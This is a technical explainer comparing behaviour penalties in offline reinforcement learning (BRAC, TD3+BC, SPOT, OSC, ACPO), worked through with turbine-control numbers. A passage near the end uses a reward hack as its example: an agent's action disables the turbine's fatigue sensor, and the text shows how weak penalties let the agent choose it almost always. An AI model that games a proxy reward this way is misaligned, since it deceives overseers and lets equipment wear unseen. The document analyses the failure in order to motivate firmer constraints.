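Total variation gives almost the same penalty to an action the technician takes one time in ten as to one he never takes. It can't exceed 1, so with a weight of 5 the penalty is never more than 5 per step. Chi-squared divergence comes closest to a ban, but it is very sensitive to small errors in the estimate of a rare probability. If the model estimates 0.1% and the true probability is 1%, the chi-squared penalty is ten times too high, while the KL penalty is only 1.5 times too high.

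### Two early algorithms

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) compares penalties of this kind in one framework, BRAC, which can apply a penalty in two ways. A *value penalty* is included in the agent's estimate of future reward, so the agent takes account of penalties it will incur later. *Policy regularisation* adds the penalty only when the agent chooses its current action. Suppose an ordinary turn leads to a road where the car will have to drive unusually for the next ten steps. The value penalty discourages the turn, whereas policy regularisation has no effect until the car is on the road.

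The BRAC experiments compared a value penalty with policy regularisation on four simulated robots, using five datasets per robot recorded from a half-trained controller with different amounts of noise. The value penalty usually scored slightly higher but was a little more sensitive to its settings. *FOCAL* (2020), which applied BRAC to learning several related tasks offline, found that on complex tasks the value penalty needed an extremely large weight, which drove the value estimates far below zero and made the training updates explode. Policy regularisation kept the estimates close to the true values.

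Wu, Tucker and Nachum also compared KL divergence with two other measures. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares samples of actions from the two policies using a similarity function. *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance that probability would have to travel to turn one policy into the other. None of the three was consistently better. *BRAC+* (2021), however, found KL divergence slightly better than MMD on two datasets from mediocre controllers and far better on two that mixed mediocre and expert records. On the mixed datasets, MMD gave low penalties to unfamiliar actions and did no better than plain imitation.

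The difference in data probably explains the disagreement. The records in the 2019 tests came from one controller plus noise, so each state usually had one sensible action, and most measures would push the policy towards it. Wu, Tucker and Nachum suspected that their data varied more in its states than in its actions, and expected the choice of measure to matter elsewhere.

Fujimoto and Gu went further in simplifying. Their method, TD3+BC, adds a squared-distance penalty to TD3 and fits no behaviour model at all. The agent chooses its policy to maximise the average of

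λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over the recorded states s and actions a. Q is the estimated value, and λ again multiplies the reward side. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies this as BRAC with squared error as the measure of distance. To keep the two terms comparable, Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so a task with values around 500 gets a λ of 0.005.

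TD3+BC has no model, but it fails in the obstacle example just as a Gaussian does. Averaged over the drivers' records, its penalty is 1.04 for hitting the centre of the obstacle and 2.04 for either route that drivers use. Only the value term can keep the car away from the obstacle, and only if the agent has correctly estimated how bad a crash is.

TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3 across fifteen datasets from walking robots. The best competitor, which fits a separate behaviour model, scored 974.6 and took more than three times as long to train. Imitation alone scored 595.3. A version of BRAC scored just 284.1, but Fujimoto and Gu took that figure from earlier publications rather than rerunning the algorithm.

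A less prominent result in Fujimoto and Gu matters more for safety than the totals. They compared the worst of ten test episodes with the average and found huge differences for every offline algorithm they examined, including their own. The difference was small for TD3 trained online. They think this is because offline agents generalise poorly to states outside the records. A penalty on actions in recorded states does little to correct this.

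### From a floor to a price

SPOT's final formula is a graded penalty, but its derivation begins with a strict limit and relaxes it twice. Wu and colleagues first require the agent to choose the highest-valued action whose likelihood exceeds a floor ε in every state:

maximise E_s[Q(s, π(s))], subject to ln π_β(π(s)|s) > ln ε for every s

If the likelihoods are right, the agent never takes an action whose likelihood is below the floor. It can still take actions above the floor with any frequency. If the technician raises the gain one time in ten and the floor is 5%, the agent may raise it every time. A penalty on KL divergence would discourage this.

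The number of states can be infinite, and so can the number of constraints, which makes this problem impractical to solve. The second step therefore requires only that the average log-likelihood over the recorded states exceed the floor:

E_s[ln π_β(π(s)|s)] > ln ε

This step removes the protection for individual states. Suppose the technician typically lowers the gain by 4 points, again with a standard deviation of 2. On the controller's scale, that action has a log-density of 0.69. Raising the gain by the maximum of 10 points is seven standard deviations away and has a log-density of −23.8. An agent that copies the technician in nine states out of ten and makes the maximum raise in the tenth has an average log-density of −1.76, which satisfies a floor of −3. It could make the maximum raise in up to 15% of states and still comply.

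Wu and colleagues say they use logarithms for mathematical convenience, but the choice also makes the average stricter. If they averaged raw densities, the agent could make the maximum raise in 97% of states. The average covers only the states in the records, and a trained agent may spend its time in others.

The third step turns the limit into a price. The agent now minimises

−Q(s, π(s)) − λ ln π_β(π(s)|s)

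averaged over the recorded states. In theory, λ is the multiplier that makes the average constraint hold. In practice, Wu and colleagues never set a floor, and choose λ by testing which value performs best. The average then has no guaranteed minimum, and a higher estimated value can buy a lower likelihood. SPOT divides the values by their average size, so the maximum raise of the gain, compared with the technician's typical action, costs about 1.2 times the average value at a weight of 0.05 and 12 times at a weight of 0.5. A badly overestimated action might well overcome the first price.

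Adjusting the penalty weight automatically does not necessarily enforce a limit. BEAR, an earlier algorithm, increases the weight whenever the average MMD is above a chosen limit. When Wu, Tucker and Nachum ran it with the recommended limit, the weight kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never met the limit.

The third step also penalises ordinary actions by different amounts. The penalty for lowering the gain by 6 points is now 0.5 nats larger, before weighting, than the penalty for lowering it by 4, although both are well within the technician's habits.

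### How the penalty performs

Wu and colleagues tested the weight's effect by training SPOT with weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and measuring the log-likelihood of the actions that each policy chose in the recorded states. The likelihoods rose with the weight, from policies that often chose actions the model considered improbable to policies that kept to probable ones. On one of the walking datasets, training failed at 0.05 and 0.1 because the penalty was too weak.

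These measurements came from the same kind of autoencoder that supplied the penalty. They show that the agent responds to its penalty, but not that its chosen actions would look ordinary to the demonstrator. If the autoencoder overestimated the likelihood of strange actions, the agent could choose them without the measurements showing it.

SPOT's benchmark results were strong for 2022. It scored a total of 773.0 on the nine walking datasets, against 698.5 for the best competitor, CQL, which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions. On the six mazes, SPOT scored 359.6, second to IQL, which scored 392.4 and avoids evaluating unrecorded actions. TD3+BC scored 677.4 on the walking datasets and 120.2 on the mazes. Part of SPOT's lead over TD3+BC may come from tuning, since Wu and colleagues chose a weight for each dataset by trying several in the simulator, while Fujimoto and Gu used one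 setting throughout.

In a separate test, the trained agents continued learning in the mazes for another million steps, while SPOT's penalty weight fell to a fifth of its initial value. SPOT's score rose from 367.8 to 569.0, and IQL's from 378.6 to 490.4. An adjustable penalty is useful here because engineers can lower it as the agent gathers its own evidence.

Newer methods have overtaken SPOT. Han and colleagues compared several in February 2026, including their own, ACPO. DTQL and SWG both use diffusion models.

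| Method | Walking (9 datasets) | Mazes (6) | Kitchen tasks (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 802.7 | 432.0 | 136.5 |
| DTQL | 798.3 | 444.8 | 134.6 |
| SPOT | 773.0 | 359.6 | 0.0 |
| CQL | 698.4 | 317.4 | 100.8 |
| IQL | 692.6 | 382.5 | 98.9 |
| SWG | 679.9 | 450.8 | 130.0 |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 | 0.8 |

SPOT's walking and maze scores match the 2022 scores exactly, so Han and colleagues probably copied them. SPOT is still within 4% of the leader on walking, but about 20% behind on the mazes. Both SPOT and TD3+BC fail almost completely on the kitchen tasks, which require a long sequence of steps. Wu and colleagues didn't report kitchen results in their main comparisons, so a poorly chosen weight could partly explain SPOT's score of zero.

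The likelihood penalty has lasted better than SPOT itself. ACPO requires a minimum average log-likelihood over the recorded states, the same condition as SPOT's second step, and adds an entropy term. During training, it raises the penalty's weight when the policy falls below the minimum and lowers it when the policy is above it. This is meant to restore the minimum average that SPOT's third step gave up, but it doesn't protect individual states. Han and colleagues reject a separate limit in every state for the same practical reason as Wu and colleagues.

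TD3+BC also remains in use, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents it as a simple and strong baseline. Han and colleagues tested it on NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with tasks from industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, where effects are delayed and records are scarce. It scored 448.6 in total, the best of the older methods, while ACPO scored 512.2. But plain imitation of the records scored 435.0, so adding reinforcement learning under a squared-distance penalty improved the total by only 3% on the tasks that most resemble a real plant.

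## What happens when only actions below a threshold are penalised?

A threshold penalty leaves the agent free inside the permitted region, but what happens outside it depends on the penalty's shape. Najib and colleagues write that their version is "effectively restricting the allowed solution space of the policy" rather than weighing safety against reward, but this claim is stronger than their formula supports.

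### A score between 0 and 1

Najib and colleagues apply their threshold to the geometric mean of one Gaussian score per setting. Let z be an action's distance from the mean in one setting, measured in standard deviations. With d settings, the score and the penalty are

score = exp(−(z₁² + … + z_d²) / (2d))

penalty = max(0, ε − score)

The penalty is a *hinge*, meaning that it is flat up to a certain point and rises from there.

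The formula that Najib and colleagues print is ambiguous. It multiplies one factor per setting, but each factor contains the deviations of all the settings. If the formula is read literally, the root cancels the repetition and leaves exp(−(z₁² + … + z_d²)/2), which is not a mean over the settings. Their text describes a geometric mean, so the version above includes only one setting's deviation in each factor. The literal version would also be too strict. With three settings and a threshold of 0.5, it would penalise 71% of the technician's own actions, compared with 24% for the geometric mean.

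The training procedure applies the penalty at every step of 100-step runs in a simulator that Najib and colleagues fit to the records. If the simulator is accurate, this covers more of the situations the new policy leads to than SPOT, which checks only the recorded states. The hinge applies to each action before averaging, so ordinary actions can't offset an extreme one, as they can when only the average log-likelihood is limited.

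### How far can an action stray?

An action escapes the penalty if its score is at least ε. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

(z₁² + … + z_d²) / d ≤ 2 ln(1/ε)

The penalty therefore starts when the mean squared deviation, measured in standard deviations, exceeds 2 ln(1/ε), which is 1.39 for a threshold of 0.5. The table shows how many standard deviations one setting can differ from the technician's mean before the penalty starts. The last two columns are for the case where all the other settings equal the technician's mean.

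| Threshold ε | The only setting | One of three settings | One of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 2.04 | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 2.15 | 3.72 | 6.79 |

On a machine with ten settings, a threshold of 0.5 does not penalise an action that is 3.72 standard deviations from the mean in one setting. A technician whose actions follow the Gaussian would exceed that distance in a given setting about once in 5,000 actions. A single unlikely setting lowers the score, as Najib and colleagues wanted, but lowers it less as the number of settings grows. Using the lowest single-setting score instead of the mean score would avoid this.

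The unpenalised region also widens as the technician's changes vary more. If changes to the gain have a standard deviation of 2 points, a threshold of 0.5 permits changes within 2.4 points of the mean. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it permits changes within 11.8 points. The controller cannot change the gain that much in one step, so when the mean change is zero, none of its changes to the gain are penalised.

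Even a correct model will penalise some of the technician's ordinary behaviour. With one setting, 24% of the technician's actions fall outside the region at a threshold of 0.5, and 3% do at 0.1.

### A penalty with a ceiling

The score can't fall below zero, so the penalty can't exceed ε, and the weighted penalty can't exceed λε per step. With a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 10, the most extreme action possible receives a weighted penalty of 5. The unusual turbine action that raised the reward by 16 would still increase the reward after the penalty, and deterring it would take a weight above 32.

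A penalty is less likely to outweigh an increase in reward that lasts for many steps. Najib and colleagues add up rewards over 100 steps without discounting later ones. If one extreme action raised the reward by 0.1 at each of the next 99 steps, it would add 9.9 to the total, while the penalty would subtract at most 5.

The maximum penalty also falls with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1 and the same weight, the penalty for any action is at most 1. An engineer who lowers the threshold to allow the agent more actions therefore also reduces the penalty for leaving the region, unless they raise the weight to compensate.

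Another problem is that the penalty almost stops rising far from the mean. The table compares it with a hinge on the log-likelihood, max(0, ln ε − ln score), at a threshold of 0.5 and before weighting. The slope is the increase in the penalty per standard deviation.

| Distance from the mean (standard deviations) | Penalty on score | Slope | Penalty on log-likelihood | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
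| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.271 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.489 | 0.033 | 3.81 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.00002 | 11.81 | 5 |

Training adjusts the policy by following gradients, so a policy that starts five standard deviations away gets almost no signal from the first penalty to move back, even if it would do better inside the region. The log-likelihood hinge still provides that signal.

The ceiling's one advantage is that it prevents very large penalties when the predicted standard deviation is too small. If the standard deviation falls from 2 points to 0.1 where data are missing, the penalty for a 1-point deviation is 49.3 under the log-likelihood hinge, which could ruin training, but only 0.5 with the cap.

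Chae and colleagues use the same hinge shape but apply it to the agent's value estimates. Their weight is max(0, 1 − density/ε), which always reaches 1 at zero density, so lowering the threshold doesn't lower the ceiling. During training, this weight pushes down the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. For problems small enough to list every state and action, they show that each update lowers the estimate for an action below the threshold by

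(α/2) × weight × π(a|s) / π_β(a|s)

where α sets the strength. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action 2% of the time, the threshold is 5%, and the agent takes it half the time. The weight is 0.6 and the reduction is 7.5α. If the demonstrator takes it 0.1% of the time, the reduction is 245α, and for an action the demonstrator never takes it is infinite. A capped weight can therefore have an uncapped effect, at least in theory and with accurate densities.

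### Other ways to enforce the same limit

An example shows how much the shape matters. Suppose the technician's changes to the gain average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the controller's maximum of 10 points is five standard deviations away. Suppose also that each standard deviation of increase adds 3 to the estimated reward, and that the threshold is 0.5, so the permitted region ends at 1.18 standard deviations. The table shows which increase gives the best total of reward and penalty.

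| Method | Setting | Best increase (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge on score | weight 10 | 5.00 |
| Hinge on score | weight 25 | 1.18 |
| Hinge on log-likelihood | weight 2 | 1.50 |
| Hinge on log-likelihood | weight 3 | 1.18 |
| Squared hinge on log-likelihood | weight 10 | 1.27 |
| Squared hinge on log-likelihood | weight 100 | 1.19 |
| Log barrier | η = 1 | 0.89 |
| Log barrier | η = 0.1 | 1.14 |
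| Hard truncation | none | 1.18 |

With a weight of 10, the hinge on the score doesn't restrict the agent at all, because the maximum increase brings a reward of 15 and a penalty of only 5. The weight has to be about 23 before the edge of the region becomes the best choice. Even at 25, training that follows the slope from a starting point more than 2.46 standard deviations out will drift to the maximum, because beyond that point the reward rises faster than the penalty.

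A *log barrier* keeps a quantity g below zero by adding to the loss the term −η ln(−g), which rises to infinity as g approaches zero. In this example, g is ln ε − ln score. The agent always stops short of the limit, at a distance that depends on η. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) applies a barrier of this kind to reinforcement learning, and notes that its solution converges to the constrained one as η decreases. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* that a smaller η also makes the barrier steeper near the limit, which causes numerical difficulty.

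Unlike a penalty that applies only below a threshold, the barrier also affects the choice between two permitted actions when one is closer to the limit. It is undefined outside the permitted region, so training has to start from a policy that already meets the limit. Such a policy is easy to find with a behaviour penalty, because always taking the model's mean action gives a score of 1, but a single large training step could still move the policy outside the region. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) keeps the penalty finite everywhere by replacing the barrier's curve with a straight line near the limit and beyond it.

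### When is a finite weight enough?

In the table, the agent is exactly at the limit when the hinge on the log-likelihood has a weight of 3, but still slightly over it when the squared hinge has a weight of 100. In optimisation theory, a penalty is called *exact* if some finite weight gives the same solution as the hard constraint.

The reason is the penalty's slope at the threshold. A plain hinge rises at a fixed rate from the threshold, so a large enough weight makes the penalty outweigh whatever the agent would gain by crossing. A squared hinge has zero slope at the threshold, so if the agent gains by crossing, the penalty for a small enough step is less than the gain, however large the weight. Larger weights then shrink the violation but don't remove it. Belouadah and colleagues state more generally that smooth penalties such as squares typically need an infinite weight to enforce a constraint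 exactly, and that only certain penalties with a kink can do so with a finite weight, under further conditions.

The weight required is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the extra reward per unit the agent would get if engineers relaxed the limit slightly. In the example it is 2.55 for the limit on the log-likelihood. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a hinge is exact once its weight reaches the largest multiplier. This is because the constrained optimum also minimises the *Lagrangian*, which is the loss plus the multiplier times the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. With a large enough weight, the hinge loss is never below the Lagrangian and equals it at the constrained optimum, so no other policy can have a lower hinge loss.

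The first step is an assumption that holds for convex problems but can fail for others, and neural network policies rarely give convex problems. The hinge on the score is a counterexample even with a single setting. Its multiplier is 5.1, because the reward rises by 3 per standard deviation and the hinge's slope at the edge is 0.589 per standard deviation. A weight of 10 is almost twice that multiplier, yet the agent still prefers the maximum increase. The theorem's condition fails here because the score flattens out.

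When a behaviour penalty has a ceiling, the weighted penalty must therefore exceed the agent's possible gain at every distance outside the region, not just at the edge. If rewards and actions are bounded, some finite weight will achieve this. With such a weight, Najib and colleagues would be right that their penalty restricts the allowed solutions, but choosing the weight requires knowing how much the agent could gain by misbehaving.

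A penalty on single actions also has to work in every state. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) applies a hinge to the estimated future cost of each action, and the hinge's weight has to be at least as large as the largest multiplier in any state. If crossing the limit earns 3 in most states but 300 in one, the weight has to be large enough for that one state. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that a hinge is exact at a finite weight, for a constrained problem of learning values from records. But the proof covers only the tabular version, where every state and action has its own entry, and the paper doesn't use it to analyse its practical algorithm.

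Zhang and colleagues tested their method with costs unrelated to behaviour models. In one task, an ant-like robot had to circle while staying within a safe area, and its average cost was 46.2 against a limit of 50. In another, a simple robot had to gather apples without touching bombs, and its cost was 0.51 against a limit of 0.5. The policies ended close to their limits, sometimes marginally over, partly because training evaluates the new policy in the states that the old one visited. The worst-case error from this substitution grows in proportion to the weight, so a very large weight carries a risk, although the results were stable over a wide range of weights.

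### Removing the unlikely actions

Hard truncation avoids the choice of weight by never offering the agent an action outside the region. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common method, which draws several actions from the behaviour model and takes the one with the highest estimated value. An action that isn't drawn can't be chosen, however high its reward. But the limit is random, because an action with a likelihood of 1% appears in about 10% of draws of ten actions and 63% of draws of a hundred. Drawing more actions gives the agent more choice but also makes it more likely that unusual actions are available.

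Another method is to reweight the demonstrator's actions by their estimated value. In *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026), the policy starts as a copy of the demonstrator and changes only by multiplying each action's probability by a positive number, so it never adds a new action. This guarantee covers only actions with a probability of exactly zero, and in practice the networks that represent policies can still give those actions some probability.

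*LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) builds the restriction into the controller. The agent chooses a point in a simple bounded region, and a flow model trained on the records converts that point into an action. If the model converts every point into a familiar action, the agent can't produce an unfamiliar one.

This restriction was not enough in a small navigation task, where an agent confined to familiar actions still got stuck at a wall on its way to the target. The policy had concentrated on the action with the highest estimated value, but that estimate was a false peak inside the permitted region. Rewarding the policy for varying its choices improved both the estimates and the route. Threshold penalties should have the same weakness, since they also leave the agent free to pick any overestimated action inside the region. A graded penalty would at least pull the agent towards the most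 common actions, where the estimates are usually more accurate.

### The Industrial Benchmark experiment

Najib and colleagues tested their threshold penalty on the simulated technician's records. They trained ten policies at a time, ran each for 200 steps, added the results to the records, refitted their models, and trained again. Half of the comparison included a *diversity* term, which rewards the policies for taking the machine through different states so that the new records are more informative. The table shows the cost (the negative of reward) for the first of the ten policies, which was exempt from this term.

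| Round | Without diversity term | With diversity term |
|---|---|---|
| Technician's records | 234.0 | 234.0 |
| 1 | 199.8 ± 3.4 | 198.7 ± 3.5 |
| 2 | 197.4 ± 3.8 | 197.0 ± 1.6 |
| 3 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 194.0 ± 1.4 |

The cost fell by 16% without the diversity term and by 17% with it, and about 90% of the improvement came in the first round. The penalty evidently still allows a policy much better than the technician's.

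The experiment can't show that the penalty made anything safer, because there is no run without it. The table also reports only cost, not how often the policies left the permitted region or took the machine into a dangerous state. Fatigue is part of the cost, so very heavy wear would show up, but a policy could reduce the total while still making occasional extreme moves.

The evidence for the diversity term is also weak. In the third round, the averages with and without the term differ by 2.8, while the standard error without it is 15.2. Najib and colleagues emphasise that the diverse policies gave steadier results, and the last row supports this. They give the number of repetitions as three in the text and six in the table's caption. A standard error of 15.2 implies a standard deviation of about 26 with three runs and 37 with six, so at least one run may have done no better than the technician,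 in which case the penalty didn't prevent a poor policy.

In their other experiment, which built hard limits on the settings into the controller, the cost fell from 216.5 to 188.9 without the diversity term and to 182.7 with it. The two experiments aren't a fair comparison of hard and soft limits, because the hard-limit one used different initial records and ran for four rounds.

### Only Support Constraint

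Gao and colleagues propose another threshold penalty, Only Support Constraint (OSC), and give a clearer account of what is wrong with graded penalties. In their grid task, the agent moves right or down and has to follow a Z-shaped path to the goal. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends with no reward if it leaves the path. The demonstrator becomes less likely to choose the correct move as it gets closer to the goal. They collected a million steps of this behaviour and trained BRAC and SPOT on them. BRAC's probability of choosing correctly fell along with the demonstrator's. SPOT did well while the correct move was common, but chose the wrong move when the correct one became less common.

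Suppose that near the goal the demonstrator makes the correct move 10% of the time and the wrong move otherwise, and that the correct move is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. SPOT's penalty is 2.20 nats higher for the correct move than for the wrong one, so any weight above 0.46 makes the agent choose the wrong one. With a KL penalty and a weight of 1, the best policy moves correctly only 23% of the time. A threshold penalty with ε at 5% applies to neither move, so the agent always moves correctly. If the demonstrator made the correct move less than 5% of the time, however, the threshold penalty would apply to it. Gao and colleagues describe grid results only for BRAC and SPOT, so the grid illustrates the problem but doesn't test their solution.

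OSC is derived from the aim of maximising the total probability that the learned policy gives to actions above the threshold. The result is a step, with no penalty above the threshold and a penalty of λ everywhere below it. A step has no slope on either side, so training can't use it to improve the policy. Gao and colleagues therefore replace it with a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve:

penalty = λ × σ(k × (ln ε − ln π_β(a|s)))

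Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), k sets how sharply the curve rises, and the denoising error of a diffusion model stands in for the negative log-likelihood. With k at 10, the penalty is 0.7% of λ half a nat above the threshold, 50% at the threshold and 99.3% half a nat below it. The penalty is therefore only approximately flat just above the threshold. Further below, it has the same two weaknesses as the penalty on the score. It never exceeds λ, and one nat below the threshold its slope is already more than 5,000 times smaller than at the threshold.

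A sharp step is also sensitive to errors in the behaviour model. Suppose the threshold is a log-density of −3, and the model gives an action −3.1 when the true value is −2.9. This error raises the step penalty from zero to λ. With k at 10, it raises the sigmoid by 0.46λ, SPOT's penalty by 0.2λ, and a hinge on the log-likelihood by 0.1λ. Gao and colleagues found signs of this sensitivity in practice. OSC's penalty performed poorly in many tasks when they combined it with an autoencoder, which they consider a less accurate density model. With the diffusion model, it beat SPOT's penalty in all of them.

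The table compares OSC with SPOT on the standard datasets. OSC's scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Records | SPOT | OSC |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, medium (3 datasets) | 230.8 | 255.4 |
| Walking, medium-replay (3) | 244.0 | 248.7 |
| Walking, medium-expert (3) | 298.2 | 314.1 |
| Mazes (6) | 359.6 | 374.3 |

On the walking robots, OSC scored 818.2 in total against SPOT's 773.0, and did better on eight of the nine datasets. Its total is also higher than the 802.7 ACPO reached in 2026, although the two scores come from different laboratories. OSC's maze result is weaker. It leads SPOT by 14.7 points, with a standard deviation of 44.2, and is slightly behind IQL (378.6) and well behind ACPO (432.0). After a further million steps of learning in the mazes, with the penalty gradually reduced, OSC reached 576.9 and SPOT 569.0.

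Gao and colleagues attribute the gains to freedom within the region, which should matter most where the demonstrator's most common action isn't the best one. They expect this to be the case in the medium and medium-replay records, whereas in the medium-expert records they expect the most common action to be close to the best. The 11% gain on the medium records fits this explanation, but the medium-replay records gained just 2%, less than the 5% on the medium-expert records. So freedom within the region explains at most part of the gains.

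Their tests of OSC's settings on one walking dataset give more direct support. A small weight worked badly because it didn't keep the policy inside the region, but beyond a certain size the weight made little difference. This should happen when the penalty is flat inside the region, because once the policy stays there, a larger weight has almost no penalty to increase. The threshold mattered more, since a permissive one let in rare actions with unreliable value estimates and an overly strict one could exclude the best actions.

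## Which policies remain acceptable under each penalty?

The policies that meet a hard constraint form the *feasible set*, and the agent picks whichever of them earns the most reward. With a finite penalty, the agent instead ranks every policy by reward minus weighted penalty, so a low-ranked policy can still become the top choice if its reward increases enough.

A single decision among four actions is enough to compare the penalties. The *proxy reward* in the table is the reward the agent trains on, which only approximates what the designers want.

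| Action | Demonstrator's likelihood | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 2 |
| C | 9% | 3 |
| D | 1% | 10 |

Action D is a *reward hack*, meaning it raises the proxy reward while doing worse at what the designers want. Suppose it makes the turbine's fatigue sensor fail, so the turbine appears to run without wear, and the action's true worth is zero. The proxy reward is accurate for the other three actions, so the designers want the agent to choose C.

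A hard rule that admits only actions with a likelihood of at least 5% allows A, B and C but excludes D. The agent chooses C because it has the highest reward of the three, and would still choose C if D's reward were 1,000.

### Reweighting by KL divergence

With a KL penalty, the agent chooses its probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π_β(a)]

The probabilities also have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. It adds a multiplier μ for that condition and sets the derivative for each action to zero:

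r(a) − λ(ln[π(a) / π_β(a)] + 1) + μ = 0

Since λ and μ are the same for every action, solving for π(a) leaves

π*(a) = π_β(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_β(a) exp(r(a)/λ) over all the actions. The best policy is therefore the demonstrator's own mixture, with each action's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward and then rescaled.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a different proof, which rewrites the objective as λ ln Z − λ D_KL(π‖π*). Any other policy therefore scores lower than π* by exactly λ times its divergence from π*, so the optimum is unique. The proof requires Z to be finite. Z is always finite for a finite list of actions with finite rewards, but it can be infinite for continuous actions, for example if the behaviour model is Gaussian and the reward grows faster than the squared distance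 from the mean.

In the example, the optimum depends heavily on the weight.

| KL weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.8% | 31.4% | 12.1% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 26.8% | 22.1% | 10.9% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 97.5% |

Reducing the weight from 4 to 1 turns D from an occasional lapse into almost the only thing the agent does. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain this with the ratio between two actions, in which Z cancels:

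ln[π*(a) / π*(b)] = ln[π_β(a) / π_β(b)] + (r(a) − r(b)) / λ

A given difference in reward multiplies any odds by the same factor, which grows exponentially as the weight falls. At a weight of 0.001, reportedly a common choice, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equally likely answers about 10^43 times more probable. The formula also gives the weight at which two actions are equally probable, which for A and D is 9/ln 60, or 2.20.

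A KL penalty never removes an action. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the demonstrator gives every action a positive probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the policy can't collapse onto a few actions. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude almost the opposite from the same formula, because they differ on what counts as collapse. At a weight of 0.5, the agent still chooses A, but less than once in a million decisions, which is a collapse for anyone who has to run the turbine.

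A hard limit on the KL divergence can produce the same policies as a penalty, but the policies respond differently to a change in reward. The policy at a penalty weight of 4 has a divergence of 0.107 nats, and it is also the best policy under a limit of 0.107 nats. If D's reward rises to 20 and the weight stays at 4, D's probability rises from 7.7% to 50.5%. If the limit stays at 0.107 nats instead, D's probability can't exceed about 8.4%, however large the reward becomes.

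### Why B and C never win without the entropy term

If engineers penalise the negative log-likelihood without the entropy term, the objective is linear in the probabilities. The agent then gives all the probability to the action with the highest value of r(a) + λ ln π_β(a), except at an exact tie. This action is D when the weight λ is below 2.20 and A when it is above 2.20. The agent never chooses B or C.

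The log-likelihood policy switches between A and D at the same weight where they tie under KL divergence, because the same sum determines how A and D rank under both penalties. The KL policy shifts gradually between them as the weight changes, while the log-likelihood policy jumps.

At any weight, either A or D does better than both B and C, because B and C lie below the straight line from A to D on a plot of reward against log-likelihood. At C's log-likelihood the line is at a reward of 5.17, and C earns 3. At B's it is at 2.52, and B earns 2. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the general point in *Position* that a fixed weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs on the convex envelope, which here is that line. If C's reward were 6, C would lie above the line, and the agent would choose it at weights between 1.82 and 2.64.

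Ramirez and colleagues conclude that engineers should state a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint. They argue that a penalty's weight has no meaning on its own, and that someone can relax the requirement by lowering the weight and pass this off as routine tuning. They make exceptions for requirements that are really preferences and for penalties that apply only to violations, such as a hinge penalty.

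Even a constraint gives little protection if it limits only an average, as the constraints in SPOT and ACPO do. If the 5% floor in this example applied to the average log-likelihood, an agent could comply while choosing D 61% of the time and A the other 39%, and it would earn more than twice the proxy reward of C.

### The spectrum from support to imitation

KL divergence gives the entropy and the log-likelihood the same weight. Han and colleagues separate the two in a framework they call Continuous Constraint Interpolation, on which they built ACPO. For each state, the agent maximises

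E_π[Q(s,a)] + αH(π) + λE_π[ln π_β(a|s)]

where α is the weight on entropy and Q is the estimated value of an action, which in the example is just its reward. The same kind of derivation as before gives

π*(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α) × π_β(a|s)^(λ/α)

The exponent λ/α determines how much the demonstrator's habits count. The table shows the four-action example with α fixed at 2.

| λ | Name for this part of the spectrum | A | B | C | D |
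|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support constraint | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 94.4% |
| 1 | Between support and KL | 6.7% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 78.3% |
| 2 | KL divergence | 26.8% | 22.1% | 10.9% | 40.2% |
| 4 | Between KL and imitation | 66.7% | 27.5% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 | Towards weighted imitation | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.02% | almost 0 |

At λ = 0 the behaviour model drops out of the formula, but Han and colleagues still call this a support constraint because of how the agent is trained. It learns by imitating recorded actions, each weighted in proportion to exp(Q/α) × π_β^((λ−α)/α). Common actions appear more often in the records, which contributes one factor of π_β. At λ = 0 the weight divides by π_β and cancels that factor, so only the value matters among recorded actions, but an action that never appears in the records still gets no weight.

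Support here means any likelihood above zero, and it offers very little protection in the example. The demonstrator takes D one time in a hundred, so D is inside the support and receives 94% of the probability.

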